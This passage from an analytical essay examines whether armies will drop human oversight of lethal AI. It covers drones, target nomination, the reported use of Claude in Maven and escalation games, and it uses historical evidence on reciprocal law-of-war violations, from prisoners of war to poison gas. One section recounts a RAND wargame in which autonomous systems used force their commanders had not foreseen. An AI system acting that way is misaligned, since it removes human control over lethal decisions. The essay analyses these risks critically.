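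There is hardly any combat evidence about drones that choose their own targets. The only public evidence for the autonomous attack near Bakhmut is the account of a drone engineer quoted by UNITED24 Media, who said that operators learned the result by flying other drones over the area afterwards. Nobody knows how many targets were there, so the hit rate is unknown. UNITED24 Media also reports that the defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation. Some systems come close to full autonomy against fixed targets. The founder of one company told The New York Times that its software can find a stationary object such as an oil tank and hit it with no pilot, though a person has presumably decided beforehand to attack oil tanks in that area.

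Invented numbers can show when letting the drone choose would pay. Suppose that a drone whose target a person has chosen hits it 75 percent of the time, provided the link lasts until the choice. A drone that chooses for itself hits a valid target 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent. If jamming breaks the link too early in a share *j* of missions, keeping the person gives 75(1 − *j*) valid hits per hundred drones. On hits alone, removing the person pays when

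75(1 − *j*) < 60, so *j* > 20 percent.

If the army counts a wrong hit as cancelling out four valid ones, the self-choosing drones are worth only 60 − 4 × 5 = 40 valid hits, and the threshold rises to about 47 percent. The advantage therefore depends on where in the flight the jamming starts and how heavily the army weighs wrong hits. A lock that works from 2,000 metres helps keep the person in the decision, because the pilot can choose the target before the jamming begins.

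A shortage of people gives armies another reason to automate. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS counted three to six people behind a single small-drone strike, including the commander who decides to attack. Automated guidance eases the shortage by cutting the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, and by reducing training to a day or less. Armies can do this, and keep soldiers out of danger, without removing the commander. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people operated all the machines remotely.

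### Target nomination

Software that proposes targets can work very fast. The headline of UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. But if an aircraft then takes 40 minutes to arrive, a five-minute check by an officer lengthens the process by only an eighth, and the officer can often do it while the aircraft is on its way. The delay matters if the target is a missile launcher about to drive off, but makes almost no difference if it is a building.

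The bottleneck is the volume of target nominations, and an army can deal with that by adding staff. Reviewing a thousand nominations a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or eleven officers on eight-hour shifts. Their pay would probably be small compared with the cost of the bombs. It would be harder to find eleven people who know the area and have information that did not come from the software that generated the nominations.

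The 2026 US campaign against Iran is the largest known case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, describes reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude was used in the Maven targeting system. Defence analysts thought automated targeting let US forces strike at a pace that human-only targeting could not have sustained. This is weaker evidence of a military advantage than of speed, because Iran had no comparable air force and the United States might well have won the air campaign at half the pace.

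The same paper refers to documented targeting errors in the campaign and says it remains unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the AI's recommendations. The most serious known case is a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In March, a group of senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to ask about the school and other civilian casualties. It is not publicly established whether software proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike knew, or how long they took to approve it. The strike was still part of the debate at the September hearing on AI targeting that Oliverio reported. The critics' warning there about hasty approval would be reasonable even if AI played no part in the Minab strike, but the strike can't be used as evidence for it until someone shows that AI was involved.

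Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If so, an army that has a hurried officer review targets nominated by AI is slowed by the review without getting much protection from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds would hardly slow an air campaign, but it would also be too short for anyone to check whether a building is a school.

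### Campaign decisions and escalation

People normally take hours or days to decide whether to widen a war or how to answer an enemy's move. That time is useful because governments spend some of it working out what the enemy meant.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore what happens when machines shorten that time. The game was set in a future East Asian crisis, and players made decisions for states including the United States, Japan and China. Advanced AI and autonomous systems were common on both sides, and the players could choose how much freedom to give them.

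The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Machines left on autonomous settings used force in situations their human commanders had not foreseen. Players also changed those settings deliberately to signal resolve. This is troubling because it gives a government a reason to loosen oversight in a crisis even if doing so doesn't make the machines fight better. The RAND team concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading an enemy's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

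A single game cannot show how likely any of this is. The team called the work exploratory, and the result partly reflects the assumptions of the people who had to decide how imaginary machines would behave. People also escalate by accident, and no second group played the same crisis with slower machines to isolate the effect of speed.

Horowitz raised a similar worry in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies that draws on military history and older research on deterrence instead of an experiment. He separated two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control. Speed can make a crisis unstable even if every machine works perfectly, because a government that expects to lose very quickly has reason to attack first. Loss of control adds the risk of accidents. Horowitz also stressed how uncertain the capabilities of military AI were,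 which makes it hard for either side to judge what the other could do. The RAND game mostly illustrates the danger from loss of control, in which machines do what nobody wanted.

An error with nuclear weapons would do so much damage that a small increase in its probability outweighs most gains in speed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that faster military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt states to delegate nuclear launch to AI. They concede that delegation could make some decisions more rational, but cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that a machine built on the assumption that its opponent is rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

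### Which game each task resembles

In the stag hunt, dropping oversight is better only if the rival has dropped it (P − S is positive and T − R is negative), while in the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock it is better whatever the rival does. Some tasks fit none of the three games because both differences are negative, so keeping oversight is always better.

| Task | Time a person adds | What an error costs | Closest game |
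|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping ballistic missiles | Seconds, out of a minute or less | A friendly aircraft and its crew | Deadlock |
| Steering a drone to a chosen target | Two to three seconds of signal delay, or the whole attack if jammed | A miss, or a strike nobody can call off | Deadlock |
| Choosing a drone's target | Perhaps half a minute, or the whole attack if the link fails early | Civilians or the army's own troops | None with a good link; prisoner's dilemma under heavy jamming |
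| Nominating targets for air strikes | Minutes, often while aircraft are on their way | A building full of civilians | Prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation |
| Widening a war or launching nuclear weapons | Minutes to days | A larger war | Stag hunt |

These are judgments, and those in the first two rows are the least likely to be wrong. A state wants to stop incoming missiles regardless of how its enemy does so. Ukraine, with fewer soldiers than Russia, would want drones that keep working when jammed even if a human piloted every Russian drone until the end of its flight.

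On present evidence, an army with working radio links would do worse by letting its drones choose their own targets, because the software is brittle and performs worse than a pilot with a good target lock. If jamming broke the link early, or the software improved, each army would gain by removing the human whatever the other did (T − R and P − S would both be positive). Both would then be tempted to do so, and would probably end up with more dead soldiers and civilians than if neither had. Still worse jamming would turn the game into deadlock, in which both armies do better if both remove the human than if both keep one.

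The temptation to remove the human from target nomination looks small, because extra staff can recover most of the lost speed. If T is 3.5 instead of the 5 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the other payoffs unchanged, the minimum discount factor for restraint falls from 1/2 to 0.5/2.5, or 1/5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the required chance of detection per round falls from 11 percent to about 3 percent. Restraint should therefore be easier to sustain in target nomination than with drones under heavy jamming, provided that a rival can detect violations at all.

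Decisions about escalation and nuclear launch most resemble a stag hunt. A government facing an enemy that still deliberates gains little by handing these decisions to a machine and accepts a risk of disaster, so T is below R. Against an enemy that can strike before ministers have met, it may feel forced to automate them. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike could also want it, even if its rivals deliberated carefully.

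## Prisoners of war and the statistical record of reciprocity

Very little is known about how armies respond when an enemy removes human approval from its drones, but armies have been breaking older rules of war for more than a century. If one side's violations regularly led to the other's, reciprocal erosion of human oversight would be more plausible, and the threat of retaliation that is supposed to prevent it would be more credible. Prisoners of war make a good test because each side holds some of the other's soldiers and can easily mistreat them.

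### How Morrow measured compliance

Morrow's model of the laws of war relies on retaliation in kind. He tested it on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, and set out the results at length in his draft chapters for IILJ's 2009 colloquium. Each case covers one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue over a whole war, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. The other issues include gas, bombing, civilians, the wounded and conduct at sea.

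Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo scored the severity and frequency of the violations, each from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two scores. Morrow then grouped the products into four levels.

| Level | Conduct over the war |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | No known violations |
| High compliance | Only minor violations, or rare major ones |
| Low compliance | Frequent major violations, though the rule still has some effect |
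| Noncompliance | Major violations on such a scale that the rule no longer matters |

Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

The evidence is often thin. A companion chapter, *Morrow Supplemental Reading* (2016), explains that the researchers had no detailed account of how Serbia treated its Austro-Hungarian prisoners in the First World War, so they scored it from the prisoners' death rate, which was more than two thirds. When they had no evidence of how an army treated prisoners, they assumed a few major violations, because they believed even disciplined armies commit some. They dropped a pair of enemies only if they had no evidence about either side. Some of the apparent similarity between enemies' conduct therefore comes from an assumption about one of them.

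### How closely enemies match

Morrow's comparison covers 533 pairs of enemies, each counted twice, once from each side, for a total of 1,066 cases. The two sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. Some matching would happen by chance, so the table compares his counts with those expected if each level were as common as in his data but the two sides' conduct were unrelated.

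| Difference between the two sides | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 33% |
| One level | 38% | 45% |
| More than one level | 7% | 22% |

Enemies behave alike much more than chance would explain. But in 135 of the 533 pairs, neither side committed any known violation, and 79 of those pairs concern chemical and biological weapons, which most armies never used against anyone. Without the 135 pairs, the share of exact matches falls to 39 percent. Combining different issues also exaggerates the matching, because if nearly everyone obeyed one rule and nearly everyone broke another, enemies would match on both even if they paid no attention to each other.

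Morrow dealt with this by estimating the effect of an opponent's conduct while holding constant the issue, the balance of power, the form of government, the intensity of the war and several other things. He then faced a harder problem. If each side responds to the other, a simple comparison counts the influence in both directions. Suppose each side's misconduct rises by *b* for every point of the other's, and that each also has causes of its own, *e*:

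*y*₁ = *b* *y*₂ + *e*₁ and *y*₂ = *b* *y*₁ + *e*₂.

If each side's misconduct has the same effect, *b*, on the other's, and the other causes of misconduct are unrelated between the sides and vary equally, a simple regression of one side's misconduct on the other's gives 2*b*/(1 + *b*²) instead of *b*. A true effect of 0.3 would look like 0.55.

The usual correction is an instrumental variable. The researcher predicts the opponent's conduct from facts that the other side's conduct could not have changed, then uses that prediction in place of the opponent's actual conduct. Morrow ran the analysis with and without this correction and with different weights for poor evidence. The main patterns remained, though the size of the effects varied.

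The correction doesn't remove every shared cause. Morrow found that both sides behaved worse in wars with more battle deaths, and he could control for that. It would be much harder to control for a food shortage that starved prisoners on both sides, or for a hatred that both armies brought to the war. Either would lead both sides to loosen their restraints independently, which would look like reciprocity.

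### How soon the other side follows

The timing of violations should help to distinguish responses to the enemy from coincidences. Morrow recorded the date of each side's first violation on each issue and estimated how the risk of a first violation changed during a war. If the enemy had not yet committed a violation, a side had about a 15 percent chance of committing its first within a month and about a 40 percent chance within a year. After the enemy had committed one, the chance was almost five sixths within five days and 95 percent within a month.

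That is very fast, and it is probably the best statistical evidence that one side's violations lead to violations by the other, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers often lacked an exact date and used the start of the nearest major battle or the last day of the month, so two armies that independently began killing prisoners in the same campaign could be recorded as starting a few days apart. Two armies might also have started at nearly the same time because neither had taken many prisoners before.

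The 95 percent figure is also an estimate from a fitted curve with all other variables set to their averages, not the share of opponents who actually followed. In the comparison of whole wars, at least one side committed violations in 398 pairs, and in 121 of those, about 30 percent, the other side committed none. The two calculations use somewhat different cases, and some wars ended before there was much time to respond, but that is still a large share. The estimate is better evidence that responses come early than that they almost always come.

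The timing of violations only partly supports Morrow's prediction that armies would break rules either at the start of a war or, if later, when they were close to winning. As the first part predicts, the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month and to an eighth of its starting level within a year. But Morrow also found nine cases in which frequent major violations began after at least a year of war, and the violator was not clearly winning in any of them. Six of the nine concerned prisoners. Turkey began abusing British prisoners after the surrender at Kut in Iraq, and Germany began abusing Italian prisoners after the Battle of Caporetto. Neither had taken many of those prisoners before then, so opportunity seems to explain these two cases better than a calculation about victory.

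### Armies that did not answer

Morrow also looked for restraint under provocation, and listed 16 pairs in which one side complied fully while the other committed frequent major violations. In nine, the restrained side had little means of retaliating; North Korea, for instance, could hardly bomb American cities. In the other seven, it seems to have chosen not to retaliate. Morrow's text describes these seven as cases about the wounded, but his note lists only five of that kind, including United Nations forces in Korea and Israel in 1973. The other two are Belgium's decision not to use gas against Germany in the First World War and Syria's treatment of Israeli civilians in 1982, a case Morrow thought doubtful.

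He concluded that one-sided restraint was rare, but his count depends on a strict definition. In another 22 pairs, one side ignored the rule almost completely while the other committed only minor violations or a few major ones. Some of the more compliant armies were probably also holding back, since soldiers can commit crimes even when their army's policy is not to retaliate.

The matched pairs have the opposite problem, because when both sides comply, each may be afraid of the other, or neither may have wanted to break the rule. Morrow accepted that he could not tell how often the threat of retaliation had worked. He also could not measure whether a response was proportionate, because he had a single score for each side's conduct over a whole war rather than a sequence of acts. The dates show when an army first broke a rule, perhaps in a minor way, but not why it did so or how far it went.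 A government that had planned to abuse prisoners all along would look the same in these data as one that was provoked.

### Treaties and clear rules

In the raw figures, ratifying the relevant treaty made almost no difference to a side's conduct. Full compliance occurred in 42 percent of cases where both sides had ratified and in 39 percent of the rest. After controlling for other causes, Morrow found that each side's conduct depended more on the other's when both had ratified. Frequent violations in those cases brought a stronger response, which apparently deterred some violations.

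Morrow's 2014 book reached the same conclusion. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) also reports that a state's own ratification changes its behaviour only if it is a democracy. Joint ratification strengthens retaliation as well as restraint, so a treaty on human oversight might make first violations rarer but more dangerous.

Conduct was worst when only one side had ratified, and Morrow took this to mean that one-sided restraint "is not a good thing". That conclusion seems too strong, because states that refuse to ratify a treaty may already intend to break it, in which case the enemy's ratification did not make them behave worse. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a state should keep its own rule.

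The draft contradicts itself on whether clear rules help. Morrow first says that armies responded about equally to clear and disputed violations, except where the two sides had not both ratified the relevant treaty, when clarity strengthened the response. He later says that armies responded more strongly to clear violations and counts this as support for his theory. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, likewise say that treaties strengthen reciprocity by clarifying what counts as a violation. Under joint ratification, only ten cases involved violations in real legal dispute, so the data could hardly settle the matter. These statistics are not a strong reason to prefer a clear line to a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment", though there are other good reasons to do so.

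### Which rules soldiers can break alone

What a rule covered mattered more to compliance than almost anything else. After adjusting for other causes, Morrow ranked the rules from best observed to worst: gas and germ weapons, armistices, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. Compliance differed by roughly one level between the top and bottom of the ranking, about as much as it changed when an opponent went from full compliance to none under a jointly ratified treaty.

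His explanation is that any soldier can break the rules at the bottom. A private can shoot a man who is surrendering, but he cannot use gas unless the army issues it. When a soldier can break a rule on his own, the enemy has trouble telling whether a violation was his crime or his army's policy. The counts for four of the issues show the contrast.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | At least one side violated | Both violated |
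|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Prisoners | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

The default scores exaggerate the contrast. Armies with no record were scored as if they had killed some prisoners and civilians but never used gas. The ranking may also reflect how useful each violation was, since an army could have military reasons to avoid gas that did not apply to sparing a village.

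Human oversight could fall at either end of this ranking. An army would find it hard to drop an approval requirement built into its weapons without a decision at the top, because a ministry has to buy drones that can attack without approval and load the software. But any tired officer can approve images without looking at them. If Morrow is right about why the issues differ, a rule about what the software permits should hold better than a rule about how carefully people check.

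Morrow found no significant difference between how strongly governments retaliated for crimes by individual soldiers and for violations that were state policy. If anything, they responded more strongly to individual crimes, and Morrow and Jo report that stronger response as a finding. A possible reason is that retaliation can persuade a government to discipline its soldiers, while a government that has chosen to commit violations has already accepted the consequences. Official violations were much worse, however. Conduct fell to low compliance or noncompliance in about 58 percent of cases where violations were state policy, compared with 33 percent of cases where individuals committed them.

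Morrow also asked whether a violation on one issue brings retaliation on another. He compared one side's unexpectedly bad conduct on each issue with the other side's on every other issue, which gave 28 correlations. Five were significant at the 10 percent level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction from what retaliation would predict. He took this as weak evidence of "firewalls" that keep retaliation within an issue. The index of his finished book, *Order within Anarchy*, has an entry for the lack of statistical evidence for firewalls, which seems more cautious. Failing to find a regular pattern does not show that retaliation stays within an issue.

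The book opens with a counterexample. On 15 August 1945, hours after the emperor announced Japan's surrender, Japanese officers at Fukuoka took 17 captured American airmen outside the city and killed them with swords. American bombers had burned 22 percent of the city's buildings that June. The officers acted under a 1942 law that made air raids on Japan punishable by death, partly to deter further raids. They responded to bombing by killing prisoners. Similarly, an army that could not build autonomous drones might respond to an enemy's drones by mistreating captured drone crews.

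### Shackling after Dieppe

The shackling of prisoners in 1942 and 1943 is a rare case in which both the response and the motive are clear. In August 1942 a mostly Canadian force raided Dieppe, a port in German-occupied France, and the Germans captured an order for the raiders to tie prisoners' hands. In October, British commandos tied up prisoners during a smaller raid on the Channel island of Sark, and some of those prisoners were killed. Germany responded by binding nearly 1,400 Allied prisoners, most of them taken at Dieppe. Britain had the same number of German prisoners handcuffed, many of them in Canada, and Germany then shackled three times as many.

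Strict tit-for-tat produces this kind of feud after an incident, and Germany made it worse by answering each step with a larger one. Britain, however, did not match the last increase. In December 1942, after a Swiss appeal, Britain and Canada removed the shackles. Germany kept its policy for almost another year, though guards enforced it less and less, and ended it in November 1943.

Retaliation in kind did not make Germany stop. The dispute ended after Britain gave up retaliating and Germany slowly followed. Britain's decision resembles the generosity that Molander recommended for games with accidents, but the long delay makes it hard to say how much it contributed. By the time Germany stopped, Switzerland had been mediating for a year, and the two sides had exchanged seriously wounded prisoners in October 1943.

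Fear of retaliation may still have set a limit. Each government held thousands of the other's soldiers, and neither moved from handcuffs to executions. Geoffrey Wallace, a political scientist who studied the abuse of prisoners across a century of wars (2012), attributes this restraint to fear of what the other side would do next. Both governments could also describe the disputed treatment exactly, and prisoners could report it through the Red Cross and Switzerland, which made the dispute far easier to settle than one about how much thought an officer gave to an image.

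### German and Soviet prisoners

Chilton reports that 4 percent of soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet soldiers, or more than three million people. He considers this contrast the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not.

The sequence of events fits that explanation badly. In July 1941, less than a month after Germany invaded, the Soviet government offered through Sweden to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same. Hitler rejected the offer. According to *Order within Anarchy*, he never intended to apply the 1929 convention in the east, and Morrow's data place Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners on the first day of the invasion. If German leaders had been responding to Soviet conduct,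 or protecting their own captured soldiers, the offer should have interested them. It is better to treat the German policy as independent of Soviet actions and the missing signature as an excuse.

Germany treated many Polish prisoners brutally in 1939 even though Poland had ratified the convention, which also suggests that a treaty was not enough. Wallace points out that the campaign was so one-sided that Germany had little reason to fear retaliation. By contrast, Britain held German prisoners throughout the war.

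Soviet conduct is harder to classify. Soviet troops also shot prisoners, and estimates of the share of German prisoners who died in Soviet camps range from about 15 percent, in Soviet records, to about a third. Many died of hunger and typhus in a country that could barely feed its own people. The Soviet government had murdered some 20,000 captured Polish officers and other prisoners in 1940, before Germany attacked it. It was therefore willing to kill prisoners without German provocation, although German crimes very probably made its treatment of them worse.

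Soldiers expected retaliation. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, quotes a German soldier who had watched the SS kill nearly 300 Soviet prisoners: "It was already clear to us that it would have repercussions." According to the same article, soldiers who hear that the enemy kills prisoners fight on in hopeless positions, and the losses they inflict make the enemy less willing to let them surrender.

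A government may even want the enemy to retaliate, in which case the threat of retaliation cannot deter it. Morrow notes that some states treat prisoners badly to make their own soldiers fight harder, since soldiers who expect retaliation will not surrender. Something similar could happen with oversight if leaders wanted autonomous weapons and needed the enemy to build them first, or at least to look as if it would.

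In the Pacific, the Allies had trouble learning what Japanese conduct they might respond to. Japan had signed the 1929 convention without ratifying it, and early in 1942 it told the United States and its allies that it would apply the convention with any necessary changes. It then kept the Red Cross away from its prisoners. Morrow (2001) says that Allied governments took months, and in some cases years, to learn how badly Japan was treating them. Meanwhile, American submarines sank Japanese ships carrying American prisoners, so the Allies could not infer Japan's intentions even from a list of the dead. American policy did not encourage brutality, but many American soldiers stopped taking prisoners in response to what they saw and heard at the front.

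### What the critics found

Valentino, Huth and Croco, in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), studied the killing of civilians in wars between states and found that ratifying the relevant treaties did not make a state kill fewer. States killed more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, fought guerrillas, or meant to annex land whose inhabitants might resist.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks. Morrow ranks the protection of civilians last, and he thinks treaties work mainly by strengthening each side's response to the other rather than by restraining a state on its own. Civilians also cannot retaliate, and armies often mistreat them where the enemy can't reach the culprits. *Order within Anarchy* nonetheless criticises Valentino and Huth's argument over several pages, so Morrow evidently saw a real disagreement. The finding is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a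 treaty alone would keep officers involved in attacks that mostly endanger civilians.

Wallace's work is a closer test because it covers prisoners in wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He found that treaty ratification and fear of retaliation played some role but did not reliably explain how badly states treated prisoners. States abused prisoners more in long wars of attrition and when they wanted to annex territory. Democracies generally abused them less, but about a quarter of democracies at war treated prisoners fairly brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well. Japan treated Russian prisoners relatively humanely in 1904 and 1905 but starved and beat prisoners four decades later.

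War aims and attrition can produce the appearance of reciprocity. Two states in a war of attrition are both short of food and guards, and both may want to put prisoners to work. Their treatment of prisoners would worsen together even if neither cared what the other did. Annexation should affect the two sides less equally, since usually only one is trying to take the other's land. Morrow controlled for battle deaths, which partly accounts for attrition, but the variables he describes do not include war aims.

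Jamming, a shortage of soldiers and cheap hardware could each lead both sides to reduce human oversight, even if neither was responding to the other. A study that compared the two sides' levels of oversight without controlling for these factors would probably find a strong correlation and could easily mistake it for reciprocal erosion.

### Russian and Ukrainian prisoners

The war in Ukraine has both of Wallace's danger signs, because it is a war of attrition and Russia has declared parts of Ukraine annexed. Both countries have ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so under Morrow's theory each side's conduct should follow the other's fairly closely.

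UN human rights monitors have described a more lopsided pattern of prisoner abuse in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In February 2025 they said they had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers, in 24 incidents, since the end of August 2024. Almost all the released Ukrainian prisoners they interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment, which often continued throughout their captivity. The monitors also documented torture of Russian prisoners by Ukrainian forces, but it mostly happened soon after capture or in transit, and generally stopped once the prisoners reached official places of internment.

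Ukraine therefore doesn't seem to have adopted a similar policy in response to Russia's. The abuse on its side looks more like the individual violations that Morrow thought armies struggle to prevent. Ukraine depends on democracies for weapons and money, and it might lose support if it tortured prisoners systematically, so its restraint may owe more to its allies than to any hope that Russia would reciprocate. Russian prisoners may also have been less willing to complain in interviews, because monitors mostly spoke to them while Ukraine still held them, whereas Ukrainians usually spoke after their release.

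Russia and Ukraine have cooperated over prisoners throughout the war. In May 2025 they each released 1,000 people over three days, and soon afterwards they agreed to exchange seriously wounded and young prisoners. Ukrainian soldiers call captured Russians an "exchange fund", and commanders who want their own men back have a reason to take enemies alive.

A prisoner exchange is easier to sustain than either policy Peeler described, retaliation or good treatment offered in hope of the same, because each side immediately receives something it can count. However, a starved prisoner is worth as much in a one-for-one exchange as a healthy one, so captors have a reason to keep prisoners alive, but exchanges do little to prevent torture.

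Rivals that wanted to preserve human oversight would have nothing quite like prisoners to exchange. An army that keeps its officers in the loop cannot physically trade that restraint for the enemy's, and if the enemy cheats, the army may not find out for months.

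## Why poison gas was used in one world war and withheld in the next

In Morrow's ranking, armies kept the rule against gas better than any other rule. In his chapters for IILJ, he judged that states had generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons. Yet the first of those treaties failed within a year after the First World War began. Many of the same countries fought each other again from 1939 to 1945, and although they held large stocks of gas, they did not use it against each other in battle.

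### How the first ban gave way

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, banned the use of projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or ...". The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a non-party entered the war. Britain joined in August 1907, as its notice to the Dutch government shows (Foreign Office, 1907).

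According to Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), the Hague ban on gas projectiles did not cover irritants, gas released by other means, or shells that also scattered shrapnel. A separate Hague rule banned poison and poisoned weapons, but before the First World War lawyers mostly took that to mean practices such as contaminating wells.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened steel cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. The cloud opened a four-mile gap in the front, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Within days a German newspaper, the Kölnische Zeitung, argued that drifting smoke was perfectly legal. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king that the Germans had perhaps not broken the literal terms of the ban, because the gas came from cylinders.

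The loophole looks more like an excuse for the attack than a cause of it. In a chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017), the legal historian Miloš Vec found little sign that international law affected the German decision, although Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the attack, later said that the chief of staff had checked its legality and had no doubts. Germans also defended the attack as a reprisal for French gas. Historians reject that claim, and it conflicts with the argument that releasing gas from cylinders was lawful, since a lawful attack would not have needed to be justified as a reprisal.

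The loophole did not restrain the victims either. Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, asked London for the means to retaliate within 24 hours. It made no difference to his choking soldiers how the gas had been delivered. Governments that limited one narrowly defined type of autonomous drone could expect the same problem. A rival would build a machine just outside the definition, and the other side would respond to what it did, even though the limit did not cover it.

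#### The time needed to match

Britain first used gas at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. The wind turned, and the gas hit hundreds of British soldiers. France released its first chlorine cloud in February 1916, ten months after Ypres. In another chapter of the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, Olivier Lepick explains that France took this long because it had hardly any chlorine industry and had to import liquid chlorine from Britain and Italy while it built its own plants. He adds that the Germans knew France could not respond at the time.

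These delays badly weakened the threat of retaliation. Suppose, as before, that a war has a 10 percent chance of ending in any month. A five-month delay then gives a discount factor of about 0.59, and a ten-month delay about 0.35. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, deterrence requires at least 0.5, so the threat of a British reply would barely have deterred Germany, and the threat of a French one would have been too weak. If German commanders hoped that gas might break the deadlock in the trenches, T (the payoff for being the only side to use it) would have been larger, and neither threat would have been enough.

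In June 1915 the French army ordered shells filled with hydrocyanic acid, which would plainly have violated the declaration. The government postponed their use, but abandoned its restraint at Verdun the following February. Schmidt thinks Britain had already become the first country to break the declaration's literal terms, by firing gas from mortars at Loos.

After that each side matched the other's new gases. Germany introduced phosgene, which is far more toxic than chlorine, in December 1915, and the Allies were using it on a large scale by June 1916. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and France began using it eleven months later. By the end of the war the armies had fired an estimated 66 million gas shells.

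The Allied adoption of gas is as clear a case of reciprocal erosion as any on record. Neither France nor Britain had chlorine weapons ready before the German attack at Ypres, and France set up a committee to organise its response six days later. Germany, by contrast, turned to gas because it was short of explosives and stuck in the trenches, and it would have had both problems whatever its enemies thought about gas.

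### A promise not to use gas first

Diplomats tried again to ban gas after the war. A treaty negotiated in Washington in 1922 would have done so, but France refused to ratify it because of its rules on submarines. The ban that lasted came out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed restricting exports of poison gas, and countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against countries that had one. The delegates agreed to ban the use of gas instead and signed the agreement in Geneva on 17 June 1925.

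The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", similar liquids, materials and devices, and bacteriological methods. The ban applies however the gas is delivered, so it covers gas released from cylinders as well as gas fired in projectiles. But it does not limit how much gas states can make or store.

Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the protocol was also a contract. The parties bound themselves only "as between themselves", so a state owed nothing to an enemy that had not joined, and if one side used gas, the other could reply with it. Many governments made this explicit when they ratified, adding reservations that they would no longer be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rule. The protocol was in effect a no-first-use agreement, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* puts it.

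In terms of repeated games, governments had written the punishment for using gas into the treaty. The reference to allies widened the punishment, because one country's use of gas could also release its enemies from their promise not to use gas against its allies. Later treaties dropped this approach. The 1972 convention on biological weapons forbids its parties to make or keep biological weapons, and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons forbids its parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Both bind each party whatever other states do, and most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting these conventions.

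### The close calls of 1940 to 1945

Britain, France and Germany all promised in 1939 to observe the Geneva Protocol, but none trusted the others to do so for long. During the war Germany produced about 70,000 tons of chemical agents, Britain about 40,000 and the United States about 135,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

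#### British plans against an invasion

In June 1940, after the evacuation from Dunkirk, Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed spraying mustard gas on any German troops who landed in Britain, even if Germany had not used gas first. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes the responses. The director of home defence warned that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its word, and that retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. One of Dill's staff wrote that some people "would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

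Winston Churchill, the prime minister, agreed with Dill and wrote on 30 June that there was no need to wait for the enemy to use gas first. The air force assigned squadrons to the task. By 28 September Churchill was writing "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", in a minute quoted in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). He may not have changed his mind, because the June minute was about gassing soldiers on English beaches and the September one was about gassing German civilians. No invasion came, so nobody knows whether he would have ordered the use of gas.

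Britain was poorly placed to retaliate with gas at this stage. In a 1940 intelligence paper, Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues concluded that Germany's use of gas would probably depend on whether it thought Britain could reply more effectively. Three months later the service chiefs, Pound, Dill and Portal (1941), reported that defences against gas were in fairly good shape but that preparations for retaliation were not. If fear held Germany back that winter, Germany partly feared a capacity to retaliate that Britain did not yet have.

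#### Bari

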